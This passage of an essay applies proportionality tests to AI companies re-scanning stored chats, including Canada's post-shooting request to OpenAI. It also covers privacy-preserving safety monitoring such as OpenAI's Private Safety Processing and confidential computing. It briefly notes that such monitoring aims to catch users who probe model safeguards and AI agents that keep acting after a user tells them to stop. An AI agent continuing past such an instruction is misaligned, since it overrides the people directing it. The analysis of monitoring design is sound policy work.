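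| Refer only on present danger | Critics of needless police visits, such as Geist, might want an outside specialist to agree | Solomon's wording would allow a referral whenever the new criteria would have led to one at the time |
| No penalty for conduct the old rules allowed | A strict believer in non-retroactivity would also forbid a referral under a lower threshold | Safety teams would want to limit an account's features while a danger lasts |

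The looser rule on notice is the hardest to fit with the GDPR. The looser rule on approval could work in an emergency if the independent body reviewed the search within a few days and could order the company to delete the results.

### The re-review Canada asked for

After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, Evan Solomon asked OpenAI to reassess a year of flagged cases under its new referral criteria. The Tyee (2026) lists a review of previously flagged accounts among the commitments Sam Altman offered. The four-step proportionality test shows which parts of the request a company could defend.

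**Legitimate aim.** The aim was to prevent killings, and nobody could seriously object to it.

**Suitability.** The search could plausibly help, because the attacker's first account was among the flagged cases and OpenAI had banned it about eight months before the attack. The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026) reports that about a dozen employees had reviewed that account, so a second reviewer would have had both the messages and the employees' reasoning. The search would be less suitable for flags that no person had ever read.

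**Necessity.** The request as reported fails on necessity because it covered every message OpenAI had flagged. Flags for spam or sexual fiction can't reveal a planned shooting. If there were nine million flags in a year and each took five minutes to read, the work would occupy about 400 people for a year. OpenAI could start with the accounts it had banned for violence, beginning with those that staff had wanted to report, which would be quicker and less intrusive.

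For this smaller group, whose messages OpenAI's staff have already read, the main risk is needless police visits. The rule on present danger reduces that risk. It might also have made the search more effective in this case, because a reviewer looking for recent signs of danger would have had a reason to look for a second account, which the attacker was using until the day of the shooting.

A re-review limited to threats to life would therefore probably pass, provided an independent body approved it and OpenAI's error rate on a sample was acceptable. The broader request would fail, despite having the same aim.

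### A re-scan for a minor new rule

Suppose that in March a company bans users from having its chatbot write messages to someone they are dating without telling that person. The old rules allowed this. The company now wants to run a classifier over every stored chat to find users who did it.

**Legitimate aim.** Discouraging a small deception is a lawful aim for a private company, so the re-scan passes the first step.

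**Suitability.** The search would do little for that aim. The messages have already reached their intended recipients, and finding the chats can't undo that. At most, the search could identify users who might do the same again.

The re-scan fails the **necessity** test. If those users continue, the company can apply the rule to their new prompts. It could also remind everyone of the change without searching anybody's chats.

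**Balance.** It would fail this step too. To find the forbidden messages, the classifier would have to examine many people's love lives, including information about their sexual orientation, which the GDPR specially protects. The company would gain almost nothing, because it couldn't fairly punish anyone it found.

This search would be unjustified even with a perfect classifier. There would be no false alarms, but the company would still be reading users' intimate conversations to enforce a rule those users had not broken.

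### Systems that keep staff from reading chats

All these rules depend on employees following them. Some newer systems rely less on trust, because they let software look for misuse in stored conversations while making it hard for the AI company's staff to read them.

OpenAI previewed one such system, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August 2026. It is for business customers with zero-retention contracts. OpenAI's safety systems had previously checked these customers' requests only one at a time. OpenAI wanted to detect people who probe a model's safeguards repeatedly, coordinate across accounts or disguise a threat as routine research. It also wanted to detect AI agents that continue after a user tells them to stop.

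The customer's prompts and replies stay in storage that the customer controls. In another version, OpenAI stores them, encrypted with keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff don't have. Automated systems examine related requests together. If they find a suspicious pattern, the customer receives the full alert and OpenAI receives only its category and severity. OpenAI can use these to decide whether to act against the account. A customer who thinks the alert is wrong can check its own records and send OpenAI the relevant ones.

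This protects the customer against a curious employee, and a thief who copied the encrypted logs would still need the keys to read them. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that OpenAI believes the technique would let it serve its most advanced models safely to businesses without keeping their data. If OpenAI is right, a rival will find it harder to argue that it needs 30 days of logs that its staff can open.

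But software still has to read the conversations. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* points out that "our employees can't see it" doesn't mean the company's systems can't. When that comparison appeared, neither company had published an independent audit of its design or explained whether a court could obtain logs from a customer's servers in a lawsuit against the AI company. The design also doesn't limit what the software looks for, so a system built to search for cyberattacks could later search for something else without any employee reading the conversations.

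OpenAI's current documentation contains other exceptions besides the one for suspected child abuse images. When OpenAI stores encrypted logs itself, it excludes them from human review unless the law requires otherwise. If it withdraws zero retention from a customer because of a severe risk, it may keep the content its classifiers flag and have people read it, under an arrangement called Safety Retention.

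The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that the system doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT plans either. It would be difficult to extend to them. A bank can investigate an alert about one of its employees, but if the customer is one person planning an attack, the alert would only warn them, and holding the only key would let them destroy the evidence. Anthropic's version for businesses has the same limitation, since its flags also go to the customer. Anthropic accepts that human reviewers still help tell real misuse from false alarms, so someone other than the user would have to be able to open a consumer's flagged chat.

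A consumer service could encrypt old chats and split the key between the company and an independent body, so that neither could open them alone. Until it builds such a system, it can copy a simpler safeguard that Anthropic uses for conversations with its strongest models, which it stores for 30 days. By default, no employee can read those conversations. Anthropic lets a small group of approved reviewers open them in limited circumstances, such as after an automated flag, and records each access in a log that the reviewers can't alter.

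Confidential computing could also help enforce the rules on re-scans. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by Tetali, an OpenAI engineer, discusses this technique, in which a protected part of a processor handles data that the machine's operator can't inspect. It can be combined with remote attestation, which proves to an outsider which program is running there. A company could set up its store so that old chats unlock only for a classifier that the independent body has approved. The company then couldn't secretly start a re-scan by changing its software.

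Tetali lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the unsolved problems with such designs. A wrongly flagged user needs a person who can read the chat and correct the mistake. In an emergency, the company may need to change a classifier before the independent body has time to examine it.
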